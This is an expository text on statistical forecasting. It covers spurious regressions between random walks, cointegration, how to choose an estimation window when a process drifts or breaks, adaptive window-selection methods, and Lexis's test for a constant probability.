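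If each forecast case prevented 1.2 cases, the stable forecast would be about 455, but the agency would not reach it by this method. Starting from a forecast of 500, the results would be 400, 520, 376 and 549, alternating below and above the stable value and moving further from it each time. If the agency instead forecast the average of all results since it began publishing, its forecasts would be 500, 400, 460, 456 and 455. They would approach the stable value because each new result moves the average less than the one before.

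A stable forecast is the best forecast for the data it brings about, but another forecast might be more accurate because it brings about outcomes that vary less and are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, the stable and the most accurate forecasts are close together when the forecast affects the data only weakly.

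## Random walks and false relationships

An insurer's randomly drifting claim rate is an example of a random walk. The average of such a series becomes less stable as the record gets longer. Two unrelated random walks tend to look related, and a longer record makes the false relationship more likely to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

### How a random walk moves

If heads count as +1 and tails as −1, the running total of a series of coin flips is a random walk. For the flips heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, the total goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0. The total is the lead of heads over tails, and after Kerrich's 10,000 flips it was 134.

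In symbols,

Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where the steps e₁, e₂, e₃, … are i.i.d. with mean zero and variance σ². If the walk starts at zero, Xₜ is the sum of the first t steps, so its variance is tσ² and it is typically σ√t from zero.

The average of the first n values is a weighted sum of the steps. The first step is part of all n values, the second is part of n − 1 of them, and the last is part of only one. The weights are therefore 1, (n − 1)/n, and so on down to 1/n. Since the steps are independent, their variances add after we square the weights:

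variance of the average = σ² × (1² + 2² + … + n²)/n² = σ²(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n).

For a random walk that starts at zero, the variance of the average over n steps is about nσ²/3 when n is large, where σ² is the variance of each step. If a fair coin adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, the average of its running total is typically 5.8 from zero after 100 flips and 58 after 10,000. The average of the flips themselves is typically 0.1 from zero after 100 flips and 0.01 after 10,000.

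### What a longer record adds

The next value of a random walk is the current value plus a step that does not depend on the past. The best forecast is therefore the current value, as it was for the drifting claim rate, and its typical error is σ. Once the current value is known, older values add no information about the next one unless the measurements are noisy.

The economists Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, thought that many economic series behave almost like random walks, since their changes are small compared with their levels. They noted that a forecast of "no change" is often adequate for such series, though better forecasts exist.

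Older values do help a forecaster estimate the size of the steps, which are the differences between successive values. If the steps are stationary and ergodic, the law of large numbers applies to them. When they are also independent and normally distributed, 50 steps give their standard deviation, σ, to within about 10 percent, and 5,000 give it to within about 1 percent. The forecaster can use σ to estimate the forecast's uncertainty, because the value h steps ahead is typically σ√h from the current one. If the size of the steps has changed, old steps bias this estimate too.

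A random walk tends to rise or fall if the mean of its steps is not zero. The average of n steps is the last value minus the starting value, divided by n, because the values in between cancel. Its standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single step. A true mean of 0.1σ is two standard errors from zero only after 400 steps, and measuring more often over the same period does not help.

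### Nonsense correlations

In his 1925 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, the British statistician Udny Yule compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for the years 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.95. For 46 independent pairs of unrelated values, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.15, so 0.95 is more than six standard errors from zero. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, called the correlation a fluke and expected it to disappear over a much longer period.

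Yule investigated how such flukes arise by drawing cards and numbered counters at random. For each of three kinds of series, he calculated 600 correlations between unrelated stretches of ten values. When the values were independent, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as the usual formula predicts. When he added the values up into random walks, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. When the steps were persistent, so that one rise tended to follow another, 58 percent of the correlations were above 0.8 or below −0.8.

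His explanation was that a stretch of a random walk tends to tilt. If it starts above its own average, it usually ends below it. Two tilted stretches correlate positively if they tilt the same way and negatively if they tilt opposite ways.

Yule based his expectation about longer records on an example with two slow waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle but close to 1 or −1 over a short piece. A longer record solves the problem for waves, because they eventually turn back, but not for random walks. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the standard deviation of the correlation between two independent random walks approaches a value just below 0.5 as the record grows. Yule had found almost the same spread with ten observations. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95 percent of the correlations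 ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

A walk of 10,000 steps, seen from far enough away, looks like a walk of 100 steps. It has more fine detail but tilts just as much, so the extra steps don't give the forecaster more independent swings to average over. The correlation between the steps of the two walks, however, does go to zero as the walks get longer.

Distance correlation has the same problem, even though it is more sensitive than ordinary correlation. It detects curved relationships as well as straight ones, and its true value is zero only if two quantities are independent. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, found that its average between unrelated random walks was 0.51 with 50 observations and 0.50 with 5,000. Between the steps of the walks, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.025.

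A common test shuffles the order of one series many times and checks whether the original order gives an unusually strong relationship with the other series. For long enough random walks, it nearly always finds one, even when the walks are independent. Shuffling destroys the wandering, so the test compares a walk with series that don't wander.

### Why more data strengthens the false finding

Economists often look for relationships by regression, fitting a line y = a + bx by least squares. They divide the slope b by its estimated standard error to get the t-statistic. If the true slope is zero and the errors are independent, the t-statistic falls outside ±1.96 in about 5 percent of samples, so people usually call values outside that range significant.

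Granger and Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and fitted a line to each pair. Using the usual test, they found a significant relationship in about three quarters of 100 trials. The t-statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, when it should have averaged 0.8, and they calculated that the cutoff for significance should be about 11.2 instead of 2. With five unrelated walks as inputs, they found a significant relationship in 96 percent of trials.

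In *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998) repeated the experiment with longer records and with stationary series. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unrelated pairs that had a significant result on the usual test.

| Observations | Independent values | Each value keeps 0.9 of the last deviation | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 51.5 | 77.0 |
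| 500 | 5.8 | 51.6 | 90.0 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 52.5 | 94.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 52.3 | 97.6 |

Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, explained why the last column rises. He proved that for random walks the t-statistic does not settle into any fixed distribution but grows without limit. It grows as √n, which we can see by keeping track of sizes. The slope is

b = sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / sum of (x − x̄)²,

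where x̄ and ȳ are the sample averages. After n steps, each walk is typically about √n from its average. The products in the numerator are therefore about n in size, and because each walk stays on one side of its average for long stretches, they don't cancel out. The sum of n such products is about n² in size, and so is the denominator. The slope therefore neither shrinks nor grows.

The residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, also wander and are about √n in size. The usual standard error is the typical residual divided by the square root of the denominator, which is √n/n = 1/√n. The t-statistic is the slope divided by this standard error, so it grows as √n because the slope's size stays constant.

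| Quantity | Independent values | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator of the slope | √n | n² |
| Denominator of the slope | n | n² |
| Estimated slope | 1/√n | constant |
| Typical residual | constant | √n |
| Usual standard error | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| t-statistic | constant | √n |

By this rule, the average t-statistic of 4.5 with 50 observations would become about 45 with 5,000. The standard error formula assumes that the residuals are independent, but the residuals from regressing one random walk on another form a few long swings, no matter how many observations there are.

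For the stationary series in the middle column, the slope does approach zero as the record grows, but the usual standard error is too small by a constant factor. The products in the numerator have correlations of 0.81, 0.81² and so on at successive lags, so the correlation time is (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 9.5, and the t-statistic is about three times as spread out as the test assumes. When Granger and colleagues used a standard error that allows for dependence, false findings fell from 31 percent with 100 observations to 13 percent with 10,000. For random walks, the same correction left false findings at 62 percent with 100 observations and 93 percent with 10,000.

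### How serious is the problem?

Neighboring residuals in the false regressions are very similar, which is a warning sign. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this similarity. It is about 2 when neighboring residuals are uncorrelated and close to 0 when they are nearly equal, and it averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's single-input regressions. They complained that economists kept publishing equations with this symptom, including one that accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the data with a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.093.

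For this reason McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues that a conscientious researcher would not stop at such a result. In his simulations, refitting the line with a correction for correlated residuals brought the rate of false findings close to the correct one. This is a fair point, but the correction works because it nearly removes the wandering. When the residuals follow a random walk, the correction amounts to replacing each series with its changes, which Granger and Newbold had recommended.

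Phillips later took a more favorable view of these regressions. In *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, he argued that they can be valid descriptions of trending data even when the series are independent. A fitted line may describe how two walks happened to move over one period, but it does not help forecast one walk from the other, because the next step of one is independent of everything the other has done.

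### Differencing and cointegration

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. This turns a random walk back into its i.i.d. steps, for which the usual test works. When Granger and Newbold tested the changes instead of the levels, they found false relationships in 2 to 10 percent of trials. They also cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and a measure of spending for 1947 to 1962. Its R² (the share of variation accounted for, adjusted for the number of inputs) was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes, so the inputs accounted for none of the variation in the changes.

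Differencing discards information about levels. Suppose the price of wheat in one port follows a random walk, and trade keeps the price in a second port about $10 higher. On average, the gap's deviation from $10 halves each week, so if the gap is now $14, we should expect $12 next week. A regression of one port's weekly price change on the other's leaves out the gap, so it doesn't predict this narrowing.

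Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, developed methods for such cases. They call series cointegrated if each becomes stationary after differencing and some combination of their levels is stationary without it. Here the combination is the second price minus the first. An error-correction model forecasts the changes using last week's gap as one input. In their tests, consumption and income were cointegrated, as were short- and long-term interest rates, but wages and prices were not.

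A longer record helps more than usual when the series are cointegrated. The denominator of the slope still grows as n², but the residuals are stationary, so the error in the slope shrinks as 1/n. Doubling the data halves the error, which would take four times the data with i.i.d. observations. A forecaster should therefore check whether the residuals are stationary before trusting a regression in levels.

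Differencing doesn't always prevent false findings either. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) reviews work showing that they can persist if the changes have correlations that fade very slowly.

### Random walk or fixed trend

A series that rises over time may be a random walk with a positive average step, or it may fluctuate around a fixed trend, as a straight line plus independent noise does. The two can look alike in a short record, but a disturbance shifts a random walk permanently, while a series with a fixed trend returns to its trend.

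More data helps much more when a series has a fixed trend than when it is a random walk. The standard error of the trend line's slope is about σ√12/n^1.5, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise around the line. With 100 observations that is 0.0035σ, compared with 0.1σ for the average step of a random walk whose steps have standard deviation σ. The table shows the typical error of a forecast 50 periods ahead, assuming σ is 1 in both cases and the forecaster knows which kind of series it is.

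| Observations | Fixed trend | Random walk with a constant average step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 8.7 |
| 400 | 1.01 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 7.1 |

A longer record also helps the random-walk forecaster estimate the average step, but the 50 future steps alone contribute an error of 7.1.

Economists disagree about whether economic output follows a random walk or returns to a trend. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser found evidence that most of the US economic series they studied behaved like random walks. If output does too, the losses from a recession are permanent unless later chance gains offset them. In 1989 Pierre Perron argued that most such series fluctuate around a trend that shifted only rarely, with the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973. On that view, output returns to its trend after an ordinary recession.

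A good fit to a trend does not show whether a series is stationary around that trend or a random walk. If someone fits a straight line to a random walk, the t-statistic of its slope also grows as √n. Ventosa-Santaulària also reports Phillips's proof that functions of time, including trends with breaks, can represent the path of a random walk. Abdikhadir (2025), in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis*, follows Perron and fits US output from 2002 to 2025 with a trend that breaks around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The breaks match real events, but they were identified in hindsight. Economists use unit-root tests to distinguish the two kinds of series, and the results can depend on whether the test allows for such breaks.

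## How much of the past to use

A forecaster can choose how much recent data to use to fit the forecast, called the estimation window, instead of starting again whenever the process changes, as Bernoulli suggested for his urn. A longer window lowers the variance of the estimate but usually raises its bias if the process is changing.

### A mean that rises steadily

Suppose the mean rises by Δ at each step, and each observation adds independent noise with variance σ². A forecaster averages the last r observations to estimate the next mean. This average has a variance of σ²/r and, like the insurer's average of rising claim rates, is too low by Δ(r + 1)/2. Its expected squared error is

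σ²/r + (Δ(r + 1)/2)².

With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the two parts add up as follows.

| Window r | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.255 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25.05 | 25 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives r²(r + 1) = 2σ²/Δ², so the best window is roughly the cube root of 2σ²/Δ². Here that is 27, and the error equals that of about 18 independent observations from the next distribution. Having a million past observations would not reduce this error. The window need not be exact, since any length between 15 and 40 has a squared error within 30 percent of the lowest.

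At the best window, the typical error is proportional to the cube root of Δ. If the mean drifts eight times more slowly, the typical error halves and the best window contains four times as many readings. More data from the recent past also helps. Measuring eight times as often halves the typical error, provided that the noise in each reading is independent, because the mean then moves only an eighth as far between readings.

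The insurer whose claim rate rises by 0.4 percentage points a year should use only the latest year if it sells 10,000 policies a year. With 100 policies a year, chance variation in the yearly rate is ten times as large, so the average of the last four years is best.

The choice of window matters less when forecasting a single observation. Adding the irreducible noise of 1 to the figures in the table gives an expected squared error of 1.06 for a window of 27, 1.20 for 5 and 1.27 for 100. Only the window of 1,000 does far worse.

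### One break at a known date

Now suppose that the mean shifted once, by δ, and that the forecaster knows when. There are n₁ observations from before the break and n₂ from after it. The average of the newer data alone has no bias and a variance of σ²/n₂. The average of all the data has a variance of σ²/(n₁ + n₂), but the old data pull it away from the new mean by δn₁/(n₁ + n₂). Pooling is better when

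δ²n₁²/(n₁ + n₂)² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂) < σ²/n₂,

which simplifies to

δ² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the old and new averages, so pooling helps exactly when the shift is smaller than the standard error of that difference. With 900 old observations and 100 new ones, the limit is about 0.105σ. Unlimited old data would lower it only to 0.1σ, because it depends mostly on the number of new observations.

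A test that finds no break does not make pooling safe. Tests usually require an estimated difference of about two standard errors to report a break. A shift of 1.5 standard errors, or 0.16σ in this example, goes undetected about two times in three, yet pooling across it more than doubles the expected squared error.

The window can also start somewhat before the break. Let λ be the share of the window that comes from before it. The squared bias is λ²δ² and the variance is σ²(1 − λ)/n₂, and their sum is smallest at

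λ = σ²/(2n₂δ²),

or at the largest share that the record allows if the formula gives more. The table uses 900 old observations, 100 new ones and σ = 1. The last column is for a forecaster who computes the old and new averages separately and gives each the best weight.

| Shift δ | New data only | All data | Best window | Old values in best window | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 900 | 0.0027 |
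| 0.105 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0078 | 82 | 0.0055 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0334 | 0.0094 | 14 | 0.0080 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.2035 | 0.0099 | 2 | 0.0096 |

In principle, some old data always helps a little, but after a large shift the gain is negligible. Old data helps more soon after the shift. With only 5 new observations and a shift of 0.5σ, the best window includes 3 old ones, which reduces the expected squared error from 0.20σ² to 0.16σ².

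Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derived this rule for regression, where the coefficients shift instead of a mean. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise increased at the break, which makes the older observations more precise than the newer ones. The share also tends to grow with the number of coefficients, since each one adds to the variance of the forecast.

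### When the forecaster does not know the break

The formula for λ requires the date and size of the break, which a forecaster normally has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated this problem 5,000 times for each of several kinds of break. In their basic setup, a series keeps 0.9 of its previous value and also responds to a second variable with a coefficient of 1. The table shows results for 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Each figure is the mean squared forecast error divided by the error from using the whole record, so values below 1 are improvements.

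| What changed | Data since the estimated break | Share of old data from the formula | Average of forecasts from all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Coefficient rose from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of the noise rose from 1 to 4 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

The formula gave slightly worse forecasts than discarding the data before the estimated break, except when only the noise changed. Its theoretical gain is small, and errors in estimating the break outweighed it. Even for the larger change in the coefficient, the estimated date averaged 62 when the true date was 75, so forecasters who discarded everything before the estimate were already unintentionally using some data from before the true break. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) later modified the method and obtained smaller errors in simulations.

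The last column shows the results of fitting the model separately to every window of at least ten observations that ends today, then averaging the forecasts. This method doesn't estimate a break date. It works best for the smaller break, whose date is hard to find, and worse for the larger one, because many windows contain mostly old data.

When a series has several breaks, old data can be more useful than more recent data. If a coefficient moves from 0.9 to 0.7 and back to 0.9, the earliest observations were generated under the current value, but the middle ones were not. A window that ends today cannot include the earliest observations without also including the middle ones.

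### A mean that wanders

A mean often moves unpredictably, without a steady direction or a single break. Suppose it follows a random walk whose steps have variance q, and the forecaster observes it with independent noise of variance σ². Much of the latest observation may be noise, so the forecaster should also use earlier ones, which would be unnecessary if the random walk were observed without noise.

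In the 1950s the economist Milton Friedman assumed that people forecast their income by exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past incomes in which the weights shrink by a constant factor with each period further back. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, he justified this only informally. In 1960 John Muth looked for a process for which exponential smoothing is the best linear forecast, and found that a random walk observed with noise is such a process. Because the random walk's steps average zero, the same forecast is best for the next period and every later one.

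We can find the weights by following the forecaster's uncertainty. Let P be the error variance in predicting the next mean. When the next observation arrives, the forecaster combines it with the prediction, weighting each in inverse proportion to its error variance, and the error variance falls to Pσ²/(P + σ²). Then the mean takes another step, which adds q. In the long run the fall and the rise balance:

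P = Pσ²/(P + σ²) + q, so P = (q + √(q² + 4qσ²))/2.

With q = 0.01 and σ² = 1, P is about 0.105. After each observation, the forecaster moves the forecast by a share K = P/(P + σ²) of the latest error. Here K is 9.5 percent, so the weights on past observations, starting with the latest, are 9.5 percent, 8.6 percent, 7.8 percent, and so on. In QuantEcon's example, with q = 1 and σ² = 25, P is 5.5 and K is 18 percent.

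| Observations so far | Error variance in predicting the next mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 0.105 |
| Unlimited | 0.105 |

Beyond about 50 observations, more data does not noticeably improve the forecast. The error variance levels off at roughly σ√q when the steps are small, so halving it requires halving the standard deviation of either the noise or the steps. Even the best equally weighted window, which covers 17 observations, does a little worse than exponential weights, with an error variance of 0.121. Averaging 1,000 observations gives an error variance of 3.3.

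A long record helps to set the weight K. In *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, Pollock writes each change in the observed series as a step of the random walk plus the difference between two successive noise terms. If the steps have variance q and the noise has variance σ², the changes have variance q + 2σ², and neighboring changes have covariance −σ². A forecaster can estimate both quantities from the record and solve for q and σ², which determine K, as long as q and σ² have stayed the same. The estimate of K need not be precise, since using half or twice the best K raises the error variance by only about a quarter.

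### Why no method can avoid the error

A better method would not remove the error floor for a drifting process. Consider two possible histories, both with normal noise of variance 1. In the first, the mean is always 0. In the second, it is 0 until 27 steps ago and then rises by 0.01 a step, so the next mean is 0.28. Observations from more than 27 steps ago have the same distribution in both histories, so they can't help distinguish them.

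The last 27 observations do not help much either. The squared differences between the two sets of means add up to 0.69, so the histories are only 0.83 standard errors apart. Even the best test picks the wrong history 34 percent of the time when the two are equally likely. No forecast can be less than 0.14 from both possible next means, 0 and 0.28. Any method therefore has at least a 34 percent chance of missing the next mean by 0.14 or more in at least one of the histories. The best window in the first table had a typical error of 0.24, less than twice the 0.14 bound.

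The same argument gives the cube root for other rates of drift. After r steps of drift Δ, the two means are rΔ apart, and the evidence distinguishing them is about r³Δ²/3. That evidence stays weak until r reaches about Δ^(−2/3), when the means differ by about Δ^(1/3).

Learning theorists have extended this to rules that sort cases into two classes, such as loans that will or won't default. They measure the complexity of a family of rules by its VC dimension ν, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. Rules that answer "yes" on one side of a cutoff have a VC dimension of 2. Suppose that the probability of any event changes by at most Δ from one step to the next. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarize the result. If the forecaster picks the rule that did best on the last r observations,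 its error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the family by at most an amount of order

√(ν/r) + rΔ.

The two parts are equal when r is (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the excess error is then of order (νΔ)^(1/3). For a family with ν = 10 and a drift of one in 100,000 per step, the window is about 4,600 observations and the excess error is about 5 percentage points, both up to constant factors.

Barve and Long (1997), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that no method can keep the excess error below ε against every possible drift of size Δ unless Δ is at most of order ε³/ν, which is the cube-root rule rearranged. They also considered covariate shift when the inputs determine the outcome without noise. The tolerable drift is then of order ε²/ν, apart from a logarithmic factor. For an excess error of 0.1, this allows the process to change roughly ten times as fast as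 in the general case.

These bounds describe the worst case, in which changes accumulate in one direction. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a process that changes by Δ at every step but switches back and forth, so it is never further than Δ from its present state. If Δ is 0.001, a forecaster who allows for the worst case uses a window of about 100 observations and gets a guarantee of order 0.1. On a long record of this process, using every observation gives an error of order 0.001.

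### Letting the data choose the window

To apply the cube-root rule, a forecaster has to know Δ, which cannot be estimated directly when each distribution produces only one observation. Mazzetto and Upfal found a method that doesn't require Δ. It uses a bound S(r) on how much error rates measured on r independent observations can differ by chance from the true rates. This bound shrinks approximately as 1/√r.

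1. Start with a window of r = 1.
2. For every rule in the family, compare its error rate on the last r observations with its error rate on the last 2r. Find the largest difference.
3. If this difference is at most 4S(r), double r and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, or if the record has fewer than 2r observations, stop and fit the rule on the last r.

Doubling the window reduces the chance error by a known amount, and the gap between the two windows' estimates limits how much the drift error can rise. If that gap is small, the longer window's guarantee is at least as good as the shorter one's. If the gap exceeds 4S(r), the distribution must have differed from the present one by more than S(r) at some point in the last 2r steps. Every longer window includes that point, so none can have a much better guarantee.

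For the rising mean in the first table, the method compares the average of the last r values with that of the last 2r, and the two differ by about Δr/2. If S(r) is 1/√r, the steps near the end are as follows.

| Window r | Expected gap between averages | Largest gap allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.71 | Double |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.50 | Double |
| 128 | 0.64 | 0.35 | Stop |

The method returns a window of 128, with a typical error of 0.65, almost three times that of the best window. The average of a 1,000-step record would have an error of 5. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that their method always comes within a factor of 21 of the best guarantee any window offers. If nothing has changed, the method uses at least half of the record and does almost as well as a forecaster who knows the data are i.i.d.

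A family may contain infinitely many rules, so step 2 cannot check them one by one. For classification, one can instead reverse the labels of the newer r observations, keep those of the older r, and look for the rule that best fits all 2r. The better this rule fits, the more the newer observations differ from the older ones. For many families, finding the best rule exactly takes too long, and an approximation weakens the guarantee.

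*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes another limitation, the earlier method's need to know S(r) in advance. To estimate the probabilities of a list of outcomes, the earlier method needs the number of possible outcomes. If the outcomes are the products the next customer might buy, that number changes as the shop adds new ones. The improved version estimates the chance error from the data and compares each new window with the shorter ones it has kept.

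Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a similar method to choose a window for the plain average. For each window, they estimate the noise from the sample variance. They estimate the error from stale data as the largest difference between the window's average and that of any shorter window, after subtracting the noise of both. They then choose the window where the two estimates have the smallest sum. If the process changed once, the result is nearly as accurate as if the forecaster had known when. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that predict share returns.

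Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare decisions instead of distributions. To test a window of k periods against a shorter one of i periods, they find the best decision for each and measure how both would have performed over the last i periods. They reject the longer window if its decision would have done much worse. They then choose the longest window that passes this test against every shorter one, a policy they call "expansion until proven guilty".

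For an average judged by squared error, the two approaches make almost the same comparison. The average squared distance of the last i values from any number θ is their variance plus the squared distance of θ from their average, so Huang and Wang's test checks whether the squared difference between the two averages exceeds a threshold. The approaches differ more in classification. Mazzetto and Upfal's method stops if the error rate of any rule in the family has changed, even a rule no one would use, whereas Huang and Wang's method reacts only if the change would have made the chosen decision worse. Huang and Wang's guarantee also covers the total loss over a long series of decisions, while Mazzetto and Upfal's covers one moment.

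Huang and Wang tested their method on visits to emergency departments in New York City, where a hospital must decide each week how many nurses to schedule. Forecasts that relied on data from more than six months back led to costs twice as high as forecasts from the previous week alone. Their method cut costs by 3 to 64 percent compared with the alternatives they tried. Visits rise and fall with flu seasons and outbreaks, so the best length of the data window changes during the year.

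Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, set the threshold for rejecting a window by resampling. They repeatedly draw a new sample from the values in the shorter window, refit the forecast and record how much worse it does on the original values than the forecast fitted to those values. The threshold is a high percentile of these differences, such as the 90th. In their simulations of financial risk, this method often did better than fixed windows and the original thresholds, though not in every setting.

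*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) gives a related method for economic regressions whose coefficients change over time. It assumes that the coefficients follow a smooth curve over a record of T observations, so a longer record samples the same curve more finely. The estimation error with a window of R observations is then of order 1/√R + R/T, which is smallest when R grows as T^(2/3). To choose R, Djogbenou fits a much longer pilot window in which the coefficients may follow a straight line, and picks the R whose forecast is closest to the pilot's. The model predicts from a few common factors estimated from many economic series, and errors in estimating those factors also affect the best window.

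### Discarding, discounting and modeling the change

A window discards old data, and exponential smoothing discounts it. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, analyze both as choices of weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. For independent data, the weighted average has a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so the effective sample size is

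1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size of an equally weighted window of r observations is r. For exponential weights it is (2 − K)/K, where K is the weight on the newest observation, so it is about 20 when K is 9.5 percent. Brock and Nagler split the error of any fitted model into a learning error, which falls as the effective sample size grows, and a drift error, which depends only on the weights and on how the process changed. They recommend matching the complexity of the model to the effective sample size. Under this recommendation, a forecaster with 10,000 observations but an effective sample size of 20 would use a model suited to 20 observations.

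Instead of discarding or discounting old data, one can model the change, for example by fitting a straight line and extending it by one step. The resulting forecast is also a weighted average of the observations, but the weights on the oldest third of the record are negative. The table shows typical errors in predicting the next mean from a record of 1,000 observations with a noise variance of 1.

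| How the mean changed | Average of all | Average of last 27 | Exponential weights, K = 9.5% | Straight line through all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Rose by 0.01 a step | 5.0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Rose by 0.01 a step, then stopped 50 steps ago | 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Jumped by 1, 20 steps ago | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Random steps with standard deviation 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.2 |

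The window and the exponential weights are never the best choice when the mean is constant or follows a steady trend, but their errors stay between 0.19 and 0.36 in every row. If the trend continues, the straight line is much more accurate and its error keeps shrinking as the record grows, so old data is useful again. The line needs about 73 observations to beat the best window, because it has to estimate a slope as well as a level. If the trend stopped 50 steps ago, the 950 earlier observations pull the line's estimate away from the current mean.

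A forecaster who models the change still has to assume that something is stationary. Extending a straight line assumes that the slope stays the same and that the deviations from the line are stationary. Muth's forecaster assumes that the steps and the noise keep the same variances. If the steps become larger, K is too small and the forecast lags behind the mean. Huang and Wang warn that a wrong model can lead a forecaster to rely on past conditions quite unlike the present ones, so they prefer methods that use only recent data.

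A model can be worth that risk when old conditions return. The insurer's claim rate, for example, switches between 2 and 6 percent, with a one-in-ten chance of switching each year. If the rate has just risen to 6 percent, a window contains at most a year or two of relevant data, while a model of the switching can use data from every earlier period at 6 percent. The model assumes that the two rates and the chance of switching stay fixed.

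That chance is hard to estimate. A record of 40 years contains about four switches, so the estimate of 10 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, no matter how many policies the insurer sells. Pesaran and Timmermann's window rules assume that no new break comes before the next observation. A forecaster who expects one faces the same difficulty, because they need to know the distribution of the new coefficients and can learn it only from past breaks, which are few in most records.

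## Testing whether a process has changed

A forecaster deciding how much old data to keep would like to know whether the process has changed. In the 1870s the German economist and statistician Wilhelm Lexis tested for change by comparing the spread of yearly rates with the spread that chance alone would produce if the probability were constant. MacTutor's *Wilhelm Lexis* recounts that he was dissatisfied because Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian pioneer of social statistics, and his followers usually assumed that the probabilities behind social statistics stayed the same.

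### Lexis's ratio

If an event has the same probability p every year, and m people are exposed to it each year, the yearly rate has variance p(1 − p)/m. Lexis's ratio is the observed variance of the rates divided by p(1 − p)/m, and it should be close to 1 if p is constant. The table shows the ratio for two invented series, with variances in squared percentage points.

| | Boys among 10,000 births a year | Claims on 10,000 policies a year |
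|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 51.9% | 2.1% |
| Year 2 | 51.2% | 1.9% |
| Year 3 | 51.6% | 2.2% |
| Year 4 | 50.8% | 2.9% |
| Year 5 | 51.5% | 2.6% |
| Year 6 | 52.2% | 3.3% |
| Observed variance | 0.247 | 0.284 |
| Variance expected from chance | 0.250 | 0.024 |
| Lexis's ratio | 0.99 | 11.7 |

Heiss writes in *Lexis, Wilhelm* that the Russian statistician Alexander Chuprov later showed that with n years and a constant probability, the ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 2/(n − 1). For six years the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the births are consistent with a constant probability and the claims are not. Multiplying the ratio by n − 1 gives the chi-square statistic that statisticians now use to test whether a probability is constant.

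Sheynin (2018), in *Studies in the History of Statistics and Probability*, translates a 1904 account of Lexis's results by his follower Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. Lexis took two years of monthly births from 34 Prussian districts. The 816 sex ratios varied about as much as ratios from random draws from an urn holding 1,063 balls of one color for every 1,000 of the other. Yearly figures for England and France gave similar results. For children up to about five, the ratio of male to female deaths was also about as stable as chance allows. At other ages, and in most other series on population and social behavior, the rates varied more than a constant probability could explain.

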